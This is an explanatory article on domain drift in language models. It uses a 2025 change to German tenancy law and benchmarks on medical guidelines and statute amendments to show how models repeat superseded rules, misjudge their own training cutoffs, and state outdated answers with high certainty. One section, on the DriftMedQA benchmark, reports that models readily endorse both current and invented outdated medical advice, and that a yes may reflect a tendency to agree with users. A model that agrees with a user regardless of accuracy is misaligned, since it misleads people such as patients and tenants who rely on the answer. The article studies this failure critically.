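# Domain drift after deployment: how changing rules and rare cases expose gaps in general-purpose language models

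## What domain drift is and how it arises

Domain drift is the gap between the cases and rules an artificial intelligence model has to handle in use and those its training covered. It particularly affects general-purpose language models such as ChatGPT and Claude, which are trained on text collected up to a certain date and then used for months or years to answer questions about law, medicine, tax or a shop's returns policy. The gap arises when the world changes after that date, or when people use a model in a field its training text barely covered. In both cases the model answers just as fluently as before, so the reader gets no sign that the rule behind an answer has lapsed or never existed.

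### One word in the German Civil Code

A tenant in Germany who receives notice from a landlord can object on grounds of hardship and ask for the tenancy to continue. Until the end of 2024, section 574b of the German Civil Code required the tenant to object in writing. Under German law, this normally means signing the objection by hand, according to the law firm CMS's guide *Electronic signature law in commercial contracts in Germany*, so an ordinary email does not qualify.

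The Bundestag's *Viertes Bürokratieentlastungsgesetz* (2024), an act to reduce paperwork that passed on 26 September 2024, then replaced "schriftlich" (in writing) in section 574b with "in Textform" (in text form), which is a much looser requirement. Under section 126b of the code, which the law firm Redeker reprints, a legible declaration on a durable medium is enough if it names the person making it. The legal publisher Haufe dates the change to 1 January 2025, and Weidt (2025) lists it among several amendments to tenancy law that took effect that day.

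*Asking For An Old Friend* (Prior, Schultz and Grabmair, 2026), a benchmark of German statutory questions, includes a case based on the amendment. A landlord gives notice on 10 February 2025. The tenant, who cannot find another flat, objects by email on 20 February and explains the hardship. The landlord replies that the objection is invalid because no hand-signed letter arrived. He would have been right in December 2024, but in February 2025 the email is a valid objection.

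A model that learned the old rule will conclude that the tenant's objection is invalid. It can reason correctly that section 574b requires written form, written form needs a signature, and an email has none, so the objection fails. Only the premise that section 574b requires written form is out of date. The damage depends on who asks and when. According to Haufe, if the landlord's notice mentioned the right to object, the tenant must object no later than two months before the notice period ends, and the landlord may refuse a late objection just because it is late. A tenant who gets the wrong answer before the deadline can still mail a signed letter and loses only the postage. A tenant who has sent only an email and asks after the deadline may conclude that the case is lost and move out.

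### Where a model's knowledge sits

The provider, the company that trains the model, gathers text and has the model repeatedly predict the next word or piece of a word. After each batch of predictions, the training program adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that turn an input into an output, to make the actual continuation slightly more probable. If thousands of pages state that a tenant must object in writing, the weights end up favouring that continuation. They contain no dated entry for section 574b that an engineer could look up and overwrite. Further training on examples of good answers teaches the model to follow instructions. After that, the weights normally stay the same until the provider trains the model again.

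A model's stored knowledge, which the research literature calls "parametric knowledge", is what it can state from its weights alone. Its knowledge cutoff is the date when its training data end, according to the provider.

A model's cutoff is the date of its latest training text, but some of that text may already have been out of date by then. In May 2024 the official English translation of the Civil Code on Gesetze im Internet, the German government's statute site, included amendments only up to August 2021, with a notice that translations may lag behind the German. Old rules also appear in text published after a change. Siegmund (2025), a lecture that the German tenants' association posted in February 2025, still treats written form as the law in force and text form as a future change. Text published before a change can also describe the new rule. The amending act was public from September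 2024, so a model with a cutoff in November of that year may have taken in the new rule as an announcement, alongside two decades of text that stated the old one as law. *Assessing and Mitigating Medical Knowledge Drift and Conflicts in Large Language Models* (Wu, Xu and colleagues, 2025) describes the same mixture in medicine, where training data combines guidance from different periods without marking which is current.

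The deployer is the organisation that puts the model to use, such as a housing advice service. It usually leaves the weights unchanged and adapts the model's behaviour through the input. It writes standing instructions ("answer questions on German tenancy law; send disputes over eviction to a lawyer") and supplies documents, such as the current Civil Code or the tenant's lease. It may also connect tools, which are programs the model can call, such as a web search or a lookup in a customer database. The results from these tools are added to the input.

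Retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) finds documents relevant to a user's question and places them in the model's input. Prior and colleagues describe it as the standard way to bring in fresh information without retraining. For the tenant's question, the system could retrieve the present section 574b, which contains the words "in text form", or Siegmund's lecture, which has a recent date but states the superseded rule.

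### Drift as a change in distributions

Let x stand for a question, including everything the user says about the case, and let y stand for the correct answer. P(x) describes how often each question comes up. P(y|x) describes which answer is correct once the question is given. The two multiply to a joint distribution,

P(x, y) = P(x) · P(y|x),

and training text and actual use each have their own. Where they differ, the difference has to lie in P(x), in P(y|x), or in both.

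Input shift is a change in P(x) while P(y|x) stays the same. A pharmacy's assistant gets questions about sunburn in July and about flu in January, and the right advice on each is the same all year. The literature calls this covariate shift. A more drastic case comes from Lazaridou, Kuncoro and colleagues (2021), in *Mind the Gap*, a study of how language models age: the word "COVID-19" did not exist before late 2019, and soon afterwards a large share of users needed answers that involved it. (Some of those answers, such as the number of infections, also kept changing, so real events seldom produce input shift alone.)

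Concept drift is a change in P(y|x), so the same question now has a different correct answer. Lazaridou and colleagues give the example of whether the United States has ever had a female Vice President, where the answer became yes in January 2021. Outdated answers can do more harm in medicine. Wu and colleagues recall that doctors thought intensive control of blood sugar helped critically ill patients until the NICE-SUGAR trial found that it raised mortality.

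A model's overall error rate shows how differently these changes act. Write e(x) for the probability that the model answers question x wrongly. Then

error rate = Σ P(x) · e(x),

summed over all questions. Suppose the housing advice service gets 90% routine questions, of which its model answers 95% correctly, and 10% hardship questions, of which it answers 60% correctly. Accuracy is 91.5%. A wave of terminations raises the hardship share to 40%, and accuracy falls to 81%, though neither the law nor the model has changed. Now keep the original mix and change the law. If 2% of all questions turn on the form of an objection, and the model gets every one of them right until 31 December 2024 and every one wrong from the next day, accuracy slips from 91.5% to 89.5%. That is a small dent in the average and a total failure for the tenants concerned. The questions themselves look exactly as they did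 in December, so counting them would not reveal it.

Whether a change counts as input shift or concept drift depends on what x contains. If x contains only the question "Can I object by email?", the correct answer changed on 1 January 2025, which is concept drift. But the tenant in the benchmark gives dates, and the correct answer for an objection emailed on 20 February 2025 has always been that it is valid under the amended code. On that reading, the change is in P(x), because questions with such dates now arrive. The practical problem is the same in both cases, since the model's stored knowledge doesn't reliably cover what the date implies.

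The same literature uses two broader terms. "Distribution shift" is any difference between a model's training data and the data it is later used on, whether in topic, region or time. "Temporal generalisation", the narrower of the two, is how well a model performs on text from after its training period.

### Four sources of failure

A wrong answer after deployment may have nothing to do with change over time.

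When a legislature, medical society or company replaces a rule, it causes concept drift in the strict sense, and section 574b is a clear example.

Rare cases can expose gaps in a model without any drift. Haufe describes two lesser-known rules about hardship objections. If the landlord's letter did not mention the right to object, the tenant can still object at the first hearing of the eviction suit. A tenant who wins on hardship may still have to pay the court costs if he did not promptly give his reasons when the landlord asked for them. When both rules apply, the tenant keeps the flat but may have to pay the costs. A model may have seen each rule many times but never the two together. The combination was as rare before the training cutoff as after it, so neither distribution need have changed. This is thin coverage, which becomes input shift only if such cases grow more common.

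The Bundestag's act also lets people join a registered cooperative by a declaration in text form, but each cooperative's articles can require written form. Whether an applicant can join by email therefore depends on a local document that a general-purpose model has quite possibly never seen. At a cooperative that requires written form, the correct answer differs from the general one from the first day of use. This is a distribution shift, because P(y|x) in use differs from P(y|x) in the training text, but it is not drift until the members amend the articles.

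Finally, the provider may replace the model behind a product. The questions, rules and correct answers stay the same, but e(x) changes because a different model is answering. This can look just like drift to the deployer, because the product now gets a question wrong that it got right last week. It is not drift in the strict sense, and the deployer won't find an amended rule that explains the change.

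These cases are worth distinguishing because their fixes differ. Including the current statute in the input helps when a rule has changed, and including the cooperative's articles helps when a rule is local. Neither helps much when the input already contains every rule but the model combines them badly. After a change of model, the deployer's earlier tests describe a system that is no longer running.

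### From classifiers to language models

Lazaridou and colleagues trace the idea of concept drift back to 1996 work by Widmer and Kubat on detecting change in streams of data. The typical system in that research was a classifier, a program that gives each item one of a few labels, as a spam filter does with email. Both kinds of change affect spam filters, because senders invent new wording and people start reporting newsletters they once wanted. Since users keep supplying the correct labels, an operator can watch the error rate and retrain the filter on recent items. This approach suits language models poorly because they answer open questions, few users report whether an answer was correct, and retraining a large model is expensive.

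By 2021 researchers commonly split their text at random into training and test sets, so models were tested on articles from the same years as their training data. *Mind the Gap* measured how much this practice overstated the models' performance. Its DeepMind team trained one model on text up to September 2017 and a control model on an equal amount of text that extended into 2018 and 2019, then tested both on 24,000 documents from those two years. They compared the models by perplexity, which is roughly the number of equally likely words a model is choosing among at each step, so lower is better. The older model's perplexity was 6% higher than the control's on one news collection, 8% higher on scientific abstracts and 16% higher on a larger news collection. The gap also widened with each month between the training text and the test text.

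The losses were largest for names and numbers, and performance declined faster on politics and sport than on lifestyle topics. Perplexity was about 110 on 287 words that had newly come into use, such as "Novichok", compared with 22 on all words. However, perplexity cannot separate input shift from concept drift, since a model that poorly predicts the text of an article about a new minister may lack the name, the topic or the fact of the appointment. A second experiment tested concept drift more directly, with 438 questions about who held a given government post in 2019, covering 11 countries. Accuracy dropped substantially as the gap between the end of a model's training text and 2019 grew.

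A model 60% larger predicted text better overall, but its predictions worsened at the same rate on newer text, and by late 2019 the smaller, up-to-date control had overtaken it. This finding calls for caution because it compares only two model sizes, 287 and 448 million parameters (weights), and predates current models. Later work is consistent with it, though. Prior and colleagues report that Zhu and others, using a dated test collection called FreshBench, found newer models more capable but often quicker to decline on material from after their release.

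Continuing to adjust the weights as new articles came in slowed the ageing on two of the three collections, but made predictions on old text worse. Supplying the missing information in the input helped more in the cases where Lazaridou and colleagues could compare the two. When a new word had appeared earlier in the document and was still within the model's context, perplexity on its second appearance was 76, against 695 on its first. When they gave models a news article from 2009 and a question about it, a model trained on text up to the end of 2008 scored exactly the same as one trained on another year of text. Both scored only 0.47 out of 1, even though the answer was in the article and the model only had to copy it.

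## Why models repeat a rule after it has been replaced

Text about an old rule has had much longer to accumulate than text about the rule that replaced it. For section 574b, a model with a cutoff in early 2025 has about two decades of text on the old rule and a few months of text on the new one.

### How the older wording wins

Training turns this imbalance into a preference. Take all the passages that discuss a tenant's objection and read alike up to the point where the required form appears. Let q be the share that continue with "in writing", and let p be the probability that the model gives to this continuation. The training program adjusts the weights to reduce the average loss,

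L(p) = −q · log p − (1 − q) · log(1 − p),

which is smallest when p equals q. If 95 passages in 100 state the old rule, the model does best in training by giving it a probability of 95%. A product that always outputs the most probable continuation will then state the old rule every time, so a 95% majority in the text becomes 100% of the answers.

In practice, providers filter and weight their sources, and a model generalises across passages with different wording. A date in the question can also help if enough of the training text links that date to the new rule. But the weights don't store rules as dated entries, so the amending act is only one more training document, and pages that state the old rule still make the model more likely to repeat it.

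*Dated Data* (Cheng, Marone and colleagues, 2024) gives an unusually clear example of how repeated training text affects which version of a document a model predicts best, though the models it tested are now several generations old. The Pile, a public collection of training text, contained three copies of Wikipedia from March 2020. The researchers collected monthly versions of 5,000 heavily edited Wikipedia articles from 2016 to 2023 and tested which month's version each model predicted best. For models trained on the Pile, it was March 2020. One of these models, Pythia, also has a variant trained on the Pile with duplicates removed. That variant best matched an older Wikipedia, because without the extra copies, older versions from elsewhere on the web had more influence.

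Readers can't tell from an answer's tone that the rule it states is outdated. A model predicts "must" or "may" the same way it predicts the rest of the sentence, and most advice pages state rules without qualification. The more heavily the training text favors the old rule, the more likely the model is to repeat it, so it may hedge least on a long-standing rule that lapsed recently.

Pęzik, Kaczyński and colleagues (2025), in *LLMLagBench*, give an example from occupational health. They asked Llama 3.1 70B, in an indirect way, whether factory workers with 15 micrograms of lead per decilitre of blood needed any intervention. The model cited higher, less protective American limits and expressed no doubt. The European Union had made 15 micrograms its own limit in February 2024, a few months after the model's training text appears to end. (The example mixes place with time, since the American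 limits were never the European rule.)

### TempoMed-Bench

Medicine is a good field for finding superseded rules because professional societies reissue their guidelines on the same topic every few years. *Large Language Models Lack Temporal Awareness of Medical Knowledge* (Guan, Jin and colleagues, May 2026) introduced TempoMed-Bench, which is built from these successive versions. The team collected 23,195 papers labelled as guidelines from PubMed Central, a free archive of biomedical papers. A language model picked out those issued by a professional society and looked for earlier versions by the same society on the same topic. After some corrections, this gave 3,411 guideline histories.

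Where the archive held the full texts, a model extracted recommendations that had changed, and another model checked that both versions concerned the same decision for the same patients. That left 721 pairs of old and new recommendations. In one pair, the 2021 Spanish guidelines on rectal cancer reserved "watch and wait" (monitoring the patient instead of operating) for trials and individually selected patients. The 2025 version recommended that doctors present it as an option to anyone with no detectable tumour after initial treatment.

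For each pair, a model wrote an exam-style question that describes a clinical situation and names the society and the year of its guideline. The answer options are the current recommendation, the outdated one, two that match neither guideline, and "I don't know". The models answered each question in three versions, with the options reordered or relabelled, to limit how much a habit of choosing the first option could distort the scores. The table shows the percentage of answers of each kind for six of the fourteen models.

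| Model | Current | Outdated | Two wrong options | "I don't know" | Invalid |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 70.69 | 15.05 | 2.87 | 2.50 | 8.89 |
| GPT-4.1 | 71.11 | 16.85 | 3.06 | 0.00 | 8.98 |
| GPT-4o | 44.95 | 7.59 | 1.67 | 36.67 | 9.12 |
| MedGemma-27B | 53.68 | 15.58 | 6.33 | 24.36 | 0.05 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 54.92 | 25.29 | 14.01 | 5.59 | 0.18 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 59.64 | 23.81 | 16.09 | 0.46 | 0.00 |

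The outdated recommendation made up 84% of GPT-5's wrong choices, although it was only one of three wrong options. For the much smaller Llama-3.1-8B, the figure was 64%. GPT-4o, the oldest of the three OpenAI models in the table, answered "I don't know" to more than a third of the questions. When it did choose a recommendation, it chose the current one only slightly more often than GPT-5 did (83% against 80%).

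Accuracy was also lower when the current guideline was newer. The decline was roughly linear, with no sharp drop at any model's training cutoff. Guan and colleagues suggest that newer recommendations appear less often in the training text, while older guidelines have had years to be cited.

They then changed the year in each question to that of the earlier guideline, which made the outdated recommendation the correct answer. Accuracy on these historical questions was only 25.37% to 53.89% of accuracy on the current ones. These figures are ratios. GPT-5, for example, scored 37.73% on historical questions and 79.7% on current ones in a run that served as the baseline for search tools. (The 79.7% is higher than the 70.69% in the table, probably because it leaves out invalid and "I don't know" answers. Doing so with the table's figures gives almost the same number.)

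A further experiment tested whether the models connect a recommendation with its dates. Using histories with exactly two versions, the researchers asked each model, for every year from 2000 to 2026, whether it agreed with the old recommendation and whether it agreed with the new one. The right pattern is to accept the old one until the update and the new one from then on. GPT-5 produced this pattern in 3.64% of the histories and GPT-4.1 in 1.82%, which would be two and one out of 55. Three smaller models never did. In 78% of the histories, GPT-5's answers fitted none of the patterns the researchers had defined, including simple ones such as always preferring the newer recommendation.

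Search tools helped unevenly. The paper's summary puts their effect at −3.15% to +14.14%, but these are percentage points, and the two ends of the range belong to different kinds of question. ToolUniverse, a set of biomedical search tools, raised GPT-5 from 79.7% to 85.3% on current guidelines and from 37.73% to 51.87% on historical ones, which is the gain of 14.14 points. Biomni, a biomedical agent, lowered GPT-5 by 3.15 points on current guidelines and raised it by 5.89 on historical ones. With GPT-4.1 neither tool moved either score by more than four points. In one failure that the researchers traced, the search had found the right guideline, but it had also added other documents to the input, and the model still answered wrongly. (How to supply a current rule so that the model uses it is a subject of its own.)

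### Does frequency explain these results?

The errors were concentrated on the outdated option, as the frequency explanation predicts. This could also be because the other two wrong options were easy to rule out. In a sample question about safety checklists for radiotherapy, one of those options removes human verification and skips the risk analysis. Few test-takers would choose it, whether or not they knew the guideline.

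The correct option may also be guessable. In that question, it is the longest of the four recommendations and the only one with the phrase "out-of-tolerance alerts", which also appears in the case description. The instructions for the question-writing model prohibited both flaws. The current recommendation is also the longest option in a second sample question, about diagnosing obesity. Two examples are too few to show how common the problem is, but other questions may well have it, since models wrote all 721 from the same instructions.

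Guessable options would raise the scores without necessarily making them fall from year to year, but they might explain why accuracy did not drop sharply at the cutoff. A model's training text cannot mention guidelines issued after it ended, so if accuracy depended only on the number of mentions, it should collapse for those guidelines. Accuracy instead kept falling at the same gradual rate, which suggests that some correct answers came from clues in the question or from general medical reasoning. Some may also have come from earlier studies whose findings the guidelines later adopted.

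Questions about recent guidelines could also be harder. A society that revises its advice after two years may change a smaller detail than one that waits ten, which would make the current and outdated options harder to tell apart. Researchers could test this by giving the models the text of the relevant guideline and asking the questions again. If accuracy were still lower for more recent guidelines, difficulty would be part of the reason.

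The results on the historical questions fit the frequency explanation worst. When a question asked for the old rule, the models kept choosing the current one, although they should do well on these questions if old rules dominate the training text. This may be partly because some of the benchmark's current guidelines are not recent. They date from 2008 to 2026, so some have been in force for well over a decade and probably appear in far more text than the versions they replaced. Frequency would then favour the current rule. Models would also choose the current rule if they could guess it from the options, because the historical questions change only the year and keep the same options.

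Separating these possibilities would require counting how often each version of a recommendation appears in a model's training text. TempoMed-Bench does not include such a count, so its results support the frequency explanation but do not establish it.

### Counting mentions

*Facts Fade Fast* (Vladika, Dhaini and Matthes, 2025) uses reviews from Cochrane, an organisation that pools the available studies on a medical question and updates its conclusions as evidence comes in. In 2011, a Cochrane review found too little evidence to say whether long-term antibiotics prevent repeated urinary infections in children. The 2019 update concluded that they may, though the benefit could be small.

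Most large developers keep their training text private, but the text used to train the open model OLMo 2 is public. The researchers searched it for the title of every Cochrane review in their collection and found that the number of mentions fell almost steadily from older reviews to newer ones. On 16,501 questions drawn from the reviews, the average score of five models was also lower for every year after 2016 than for any year before. The researchers put the models' training cutoffs in 2023, so the cutoffs cannot explain a decline that began six years earlier. However, as with TempoMed-Bench, the newer questions may have been harder.

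MedChangeQA, their test of superseded knowledge, contains the 512 questions on which a later review changed the verdict. Eight models labelled each claim as supported, refuted or lacking enough information. The researchers scored the answers separately against the latest and outdated verdicts using F1, an accuracy measure that here gives the three labels equal weight. GPT-4o (August 2024 version) scored 34.1 out of 100 on the outdated verdicts and 31.1 on the latest. DeepSeek-V3 gave the outdated verdict most often, in 40.6% of cases.

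These effects are weak. A model guessing at random among three labels would pick the outdated verdict a third of the time, and the eight models ranged from 32.0% to 40.6%. Llama 3.3 70B and OLMo 2 leaned towards the latest verdicts, by 34.1 to 26.7 and 33.2 to 29.3 respectively. OLMo 2 is the only general-purpose model of the eight whose training text has been shown to favour older reviews, yet it did not favour their conclusions.

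The mix of labels further complicates the comparison. Many outdated verdicts were "not enough information", which later studies changed to a yes or a no. A model that always answered "supported" would match 221 of the latest verdicts and only 152 of the outdated ones, so it would appear up to date even with no information from the reviews. The count of mentions is therefore better evidence than the scores. It confirms the premise of the frequency explanation, that older findings take up more of the training text, but does not show how much this affects a given answer.

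### Agreeing with both versions

Some apparent errors about old rules may be unrelated to the rules' age. Wu and colleagues built DriftMedQA in 2025 from 195 recommendations in current guidelines on diabetes and on infections in people with HIV. For each recommendation, they wrote a contradictory "outdated" version by hand, for example by changing a blood-sugar threshold or replacing one drug with another. They then used Qwen2.5-72B, a language model, to turn each current and "outdated" recommendation into eleven short patient scenarios, ten of which added a complication such as a patient's self-diagnosis or lack of money. This produced 4,290 cases in which a model had to endorse or reject the advice.

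GPT-4o endorsed 90% of the current advice but rejected only 39.5% of the "outdated" advice. For Qwen2.5-72B, the figures were 92% and 27.8%. Larger models were not reliably better, and the far smaller Ministral-8B rejected 80% of the "outdated" advice. But even Ministral-8B, the most consistent of the seven models, endorsed both versions of the advice in 34% of the pairs where it endorsed at least one.

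The researchers invented the outdated versions, so the models cannot have learned to prefer them from decades of old text, except where an invented version happens to match a real earlier rule. DriftMedQA therefore provides little evidence about the effect of how often a rule appears in training text. It mainly measures how readily models approve any plausible medical statement. A model that approved everything would score 100% on the current advice and 0% on the rest, for an average of 50%. GPT-4o had the best average of the seven models, at 65%. The same tendency appears in TempoMed-Bench's year-by-year experiment, where MedGemma-4B agreed with both the old and the new recommendation for every year in 53% of the histories.

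When a user asks a model to confirm a rule that has been replaced, the model may say yes because its training text is old or because it tends to agree with users. A tenant who asks "Do I have to object in writing?" cannot tell from a yes which of these is the cause.

### Legal chatbots and a 2018 amendment

If the amount of old text matters, models should sometimes get a rule wrong even when it changed well before their training data ends. Indian contract law may be an example. When one side breaks a contract, the other may ask a court for specific performance, an order to do what the contract promised. Courts used to have discretion over whether to grant such orders, but the Specific Relief (Amendment) Act of 2018 made them the default, with some exceptions.

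In *Can Legal AI Know When It Is Wrong?*, John, Singh and Panachakel (2026) tested three consumer chatbots early that year: ChatGPT with GPT-5.2, Meta AI inside WhatsApp, and Perplexity, which searches the web before it answers. Each received 60 short contract disputes in six groups of ten. On the ten cases about the 2018 amendments, ChatGPT was correct in 70%, Perplexity in 60% and Meta AI in 50%. On the other fifty cases, their accuracy was 92%, 80% and 72%.

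John and colleagues suspect "precedent overfitting", their term for a large body of old judgments outweighing a newer statute. They acknowledge that they cannot confirm this from outside the systems. The data are also thin. With ten cases in a group, one answer moves the score by ten points, and each chatbot got only one more case right in the damages group, which is unrelated to the amendment, than in the amendment group. At least two of the ten "amendment" cases depend on older law, including one that the researchers label a control.

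Not every error repeated a superseded rule. The amended act lets the injured party hire someone else and recover the cost, but only after at least 30 days' written notice. Perplexity gave a seven-day period, which appears in neither version of the law. Meta AI's error fits the pattern of repeating superseded rules better. Asked whether the amendment covers older contracts, it treated a 2022 Supreme Court ruling as settled law, although the court had recalled that ruling in late 2024. The audit is at most suggestive evidence of this pattern.

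The audit also had each chatbot rate its certainty from 1 to 10. Meta AI got 19 of the 60 cases wrong and rated its certainty 9 or 10 on all 19. Perplexity gave ratings that high on nine of its 14 errors, and ChatGPT on four of its seven. The prompt told the chatbots to act as a Supreme Court judge and deliver a definitive verdict, which probably pushed the ratings up. Earlier research cited in the audit found that models' confidence mostly predicted whether their answers to standard question sets were right, but a lawyer shouldn't rely on that when a statute has changed.

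### Why a stated cutoff is a poor guide

The provider's cutoff date is therefore less informative than it looks, because a model's answers depend on all of its training text, not just the newest.

Cheng and colleagues introduced the term "effective cutoff" for the date of the version of a source that a model reproduces best, and found that this date can differ between sources within the same model. Their clearest example was RedPajama, a family of open models from 2023. The models' training text included a March 2023 copy of Wikipedia, yet they best matched the 2019 version. More than 80% of the Wikipedia documents in the training text were versions from before 2023.

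The researchers traced this to two causes. Developers add recent web crawls to get fresh text, but those crawls also collect copies of articles that are years old. Developers also run software to remove duplicates, but it misses copies that differ only in spacing or citation numbers. As a result, the training data contains many old versions of an article and only one copy of the newest.

The later measurement by Pęzik and colleagues does not require access to the training text or to a model's probabilities. They wrote 1,713 questions about news events from 2021 to 2025 that nobody could have answered before the events happened, asked each model the questions in date order, and used a statistical method to find the points where accuracy drops. A score of 2 means full agreement with the reference answer and 0 means none.

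For Grok 4, the method's estimate matched the provider's stated cutoff of November 2024, when accuracy fell. The average score of OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B dropped from 0.72 to 0.19 in September 2023, ten months before its stated cutoff of July 2024. After that point, the model still attempted about two thirds of the questions.

Claude Sonnet 4 has a stated cutoff of January 2025. Its score fell from 1.25 to 0.93 in February 2023 and then to 0.05 in December 2024, so its knowledge of the almost two years before the cutoff was patchier than its knowledge of earlier events. Part of the first drop came from the model declining more questions (47%, up from 29%). The researchers suggest that Anthropic may have trained the model in stages, with less material from the later period. But Kimi K2, Gemma 3 27B and two Mistral models also show a drop in February 2023, and five models from four developers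 are unlikely to share a training schedule. A common source of web text, or a change in the news questions themselves, seems at least as plausible.

Asking the model for its cutoff is even less reliable. Grok 4 gave November 2023, a year too early, and GPT-OSS-120B gave September 2021, about two years before the measured drop. A model predicts its answer about its own training from text, as it does any other answer, and much of that text predates the model.

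Even a well-measured cutoff applies only to the kind of question used to measure it. News stories appear in dozens of outlets within a day, while an amendment to a tax or tenancy statute may get only a few notices from law firms. Cheng and colleagues warn of a user who relies on a model for tax advice because its stated cutoff is 2023, although the model reproduces the 2022 tax code. To find out which version of section 574b its model has stored, a housing advice service will learn more from asking the model a few differently worded questions about the section than from the date on the provider's website.

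## Applying the version of the law that was in force

Courts generally judge events by the law that applied when they happened, so the answer to a legal question depends on a date even when the question doesn't mention one. A model may apply old law to new facts, as with the tenant's email of February 2025. It may also apply new law to old facts, and training on more recent text can make that mistake more likely.

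Prior and colleagues give the example of a traffic stop on 3 March 2017. The driver smells of alcohol and slurs his speech, so a police officer orders a blood sample. A judge is on duty at the local court, but the officer doesn't call because he believes he can decide such cases himself. At the time, section 81a of the German Code of Criminal Procedure reserved the order for a judge unless the delay would endanger the investigation, so the officer acted unlawfully. An amendment that took effect on 24 August 2017 lets the police order blood samples themselves for certain traffic offences, including drunk driving. The same order would have been lawful that autumn, so a model that applies today's section 81a will wrongly classify the March order as lawful.

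### Building questions from amendments

The benchmark by Prior and colleagues consists of cases like this one, in which an amendment changes the answer. Germany has no public, authoritative, machine-readable archive of past statute versions, so the team used buzer.de, a private website with unofficial versions and their dates. They covered six statutes, including the Civil Code, the Income Tax Act and the Commercial Code. A program picked a section at random and gave successive versions of it to Gemini 3 Pro Preview, a Google model. If the model found a substantive change, such as a new deadline or threshold, it wrote a case whose answer depended on it and supplied the answer.

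Two senior law students and a qualified lawyer reviewed 697 of these pairs and accepted 312. They rejected the others mainly because the amendment was only editorial, both versions led to the same result, the question combined several issues, or the answer contained legal errors. Gemini had already classified the amendments as substantive, so its check was evidently unreliable.

The accepted questions are of three types:

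- 115 post-cutoff questions turn on amendments made after 1 November 2024, when the training data of the models tested on them had already ended.
- 113 pre-amendment questions require an older version of a single section.
- 84 multi-provision questions require several sections, at least one of them in an older version.

In one question that involves several provisions, an auditor negligently approves faulty accounts in March 2020 and the company loses €1.2 million. At that time, Section 323 of the Commercial Code capped the auditor's liability at €1 million. The cap for such companies is now €1.5 million, so a model that applies current law will award the full €1.2 million instead of €1 million.

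Each model answered in four settings: from stored knowledge alone, with web search, and with two retrieval systems that filter statutes by date.

### The date filter

Both retrieval systems follow the same steps:

1. **Extract the date.** A text pattern finds the date of the facts, d, in the question.
2. **Identify the statute.** The language model names the code that governs the case.
3. **Discard other versions.** The program keeps a version of a section only if its first day in force ≤ d ≤ its last day in force.
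4. **Retrieve.** One system converts the question and the remaining passages into lists of numbers that represent their meaning, and selects the six passages closest to the question. The other shows the model the statute's table of contents and has it choose sections. Both then fetch the full text of the selected sections.
5. **Answer.** The model answers the question with those sections in its input.

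For the traffic stop, the first step gives d = 3 March 2017. The question mentions only the Criminal Code, which makes drunk driving an offence, but the dispute is about who may order the blood sample, so the model has to name the Code of Criminal Procedure. One version of section 81a applied until 23 August 2017 and the next from 24 August, so the program drops the later one. A search for passages on blood samples can then return only the older text, which has no exception for traffic offences. The model still has to apply that text by recognising that a judge was available and nothing justified bypassing one.

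Similarity search alone would struggle to choose between the two versions. *Temporal Misgrounding in Legal RAG* (Cymbler, Guez and Fabre, 2026) notes that successive versions of an article often differ by a single rate or threshold, so their numerical representations are almost identical. When Prior and colleagues removed the date filter for some of their questions, accuracy fell substantially, though they give no figures.

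### Results on German law

A model judge, Gemini 3 Flash Preview, compared each response with the approved answer. It gave separate marks from 0 to 1 for the outcome, the reasoning, the provisions cited and the version of the law applied. The table shows the percentage of responses with a full mark for outcome.

| Model | Question type | Unaided | Web search | Date filter, contents | Date filter, similarity |
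|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-5.1 | Post-cutoff | 40.00 | 46.96 | 83.48 | 83.48 |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | Post-cutoff | 24.35 | 63.48 | 83.48 | 86.96 |
| ChatGPT-5.2 | Pre-amendment | 49.56 | 46.90 | 72.57 | 72.57 |
| ChatGPT-5.2 | Multi-provision | 42.86 | 39.29 | 61.90 | 57.14 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Pre-amendment | 35.40 | 63.72 | 81.42 | 78.76 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Multi-provision | 26.19 | 64.29 | 78.57 | 73.81 |
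| DeepSeek v3.2 | Pre-amendment | 37.17 | 39.82 | 44.25 | 50.44 |
| DeepSeek v3.2 | Multi-provision | 27.38 | 29.76 | 45.24 | 39.29 |

Many of the questions have a yes-or-no answer, so guessing would get about half of those right. Unaided, both models did worse than that on the post-cutoff questions. This would be expected if they applied superseded rules, since the experts kept only questions on which the old rule gives the wrong result. Refusals account for part of Claude Sonnet 3.7's low score, but it was right on only about 30% of the 93 questions it did answer.

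Web search helped Claude Sonnet 3.7 far more than ChatGPT-5.1. This may be because both models could answer without searching, and a model that has learned a complete but outdated rule may not search.

A correct outcome often came with flawed reasoning. None of the unaided responses to post-cutoff questions earned a full mark for reasoning, which is what Prior and colleagues mean when they write that reasoning "dropped to 0%". With the date filter, only 46% to 51% earned a full mark. The paper's figures show average marks, which are higher because imperfect responses could earn partial credit. The unaided responses earned some, and with the filter the average for reasoning was at least 0.78, so the imperfect responses must have earned more than half marks on average.

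They also write that the models rarely signalled uncertainty. That is true of ChatGPT-5.1, which refused none of the post-cutoff questions, but Claude Sonnet 3.7 refused 22 of those 115 questions and Claude Opus 4.5 refused 25 of the 113 pre-amendment questions. The prompt told the models to rely only on the legal texts provided and to refuse if the information was insufficient. In the unaided setting they received no legal texts, so a model that followed the prompt literally would have refused every question. The refusal counts are therefore weak evidence of how often a model would express doubt to an ordinary user.

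The date filter also helped some models more than others. It more than doubled Claude Opus 4.5's score on pre-amendment questions, but DeepSeek v3.2 still got about half of them wrong. This weakens the researchers' conclusion that current models can generally do the legal reasoning once they have the right text. ChatGPT-5.2 lost some marks by declining to answer. It declined one pre-amendment question on its own, but 15 with one retrieval system and 11 with the other.

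Cymbler and colleagues object to the use of a model judge, which could accept an answer from the wrong period because it matches the judge's stored knowledge. Giving the judge the approved answer reduces this risk. A legal expert also marked 192 of the responses independently and agreed closely with the judge on outcomes (a kappa of 0.86, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance). They agreed much less on whether the response cited the right provisions (0.55), so the outcome scores are more reliable.

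### Do models prefer newer law?

Recency bias is a tendency to apply a newer provision when an older one governs the facts. Prior and colleagues looked for it by splitting the pre-amendment and multi-provision questions at 30 October 2014 and comparing marks on older and more recent facts. With web search, average outcome marks were 0.20 to 0.24 higher on the recent questions. The differences in the other settings were not statistically significant, and the researchers call their evidence mixed.

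They attribute the gap to search engines that favour fresh pages. Old versions of a statute may also be harder to find online. Either way, the problem would be in the search results, not in the model's stored knowledge. The comparison is indirect, though. All these questions need a superseded version, and lower marks on older facts do not show which version the model applied instead.

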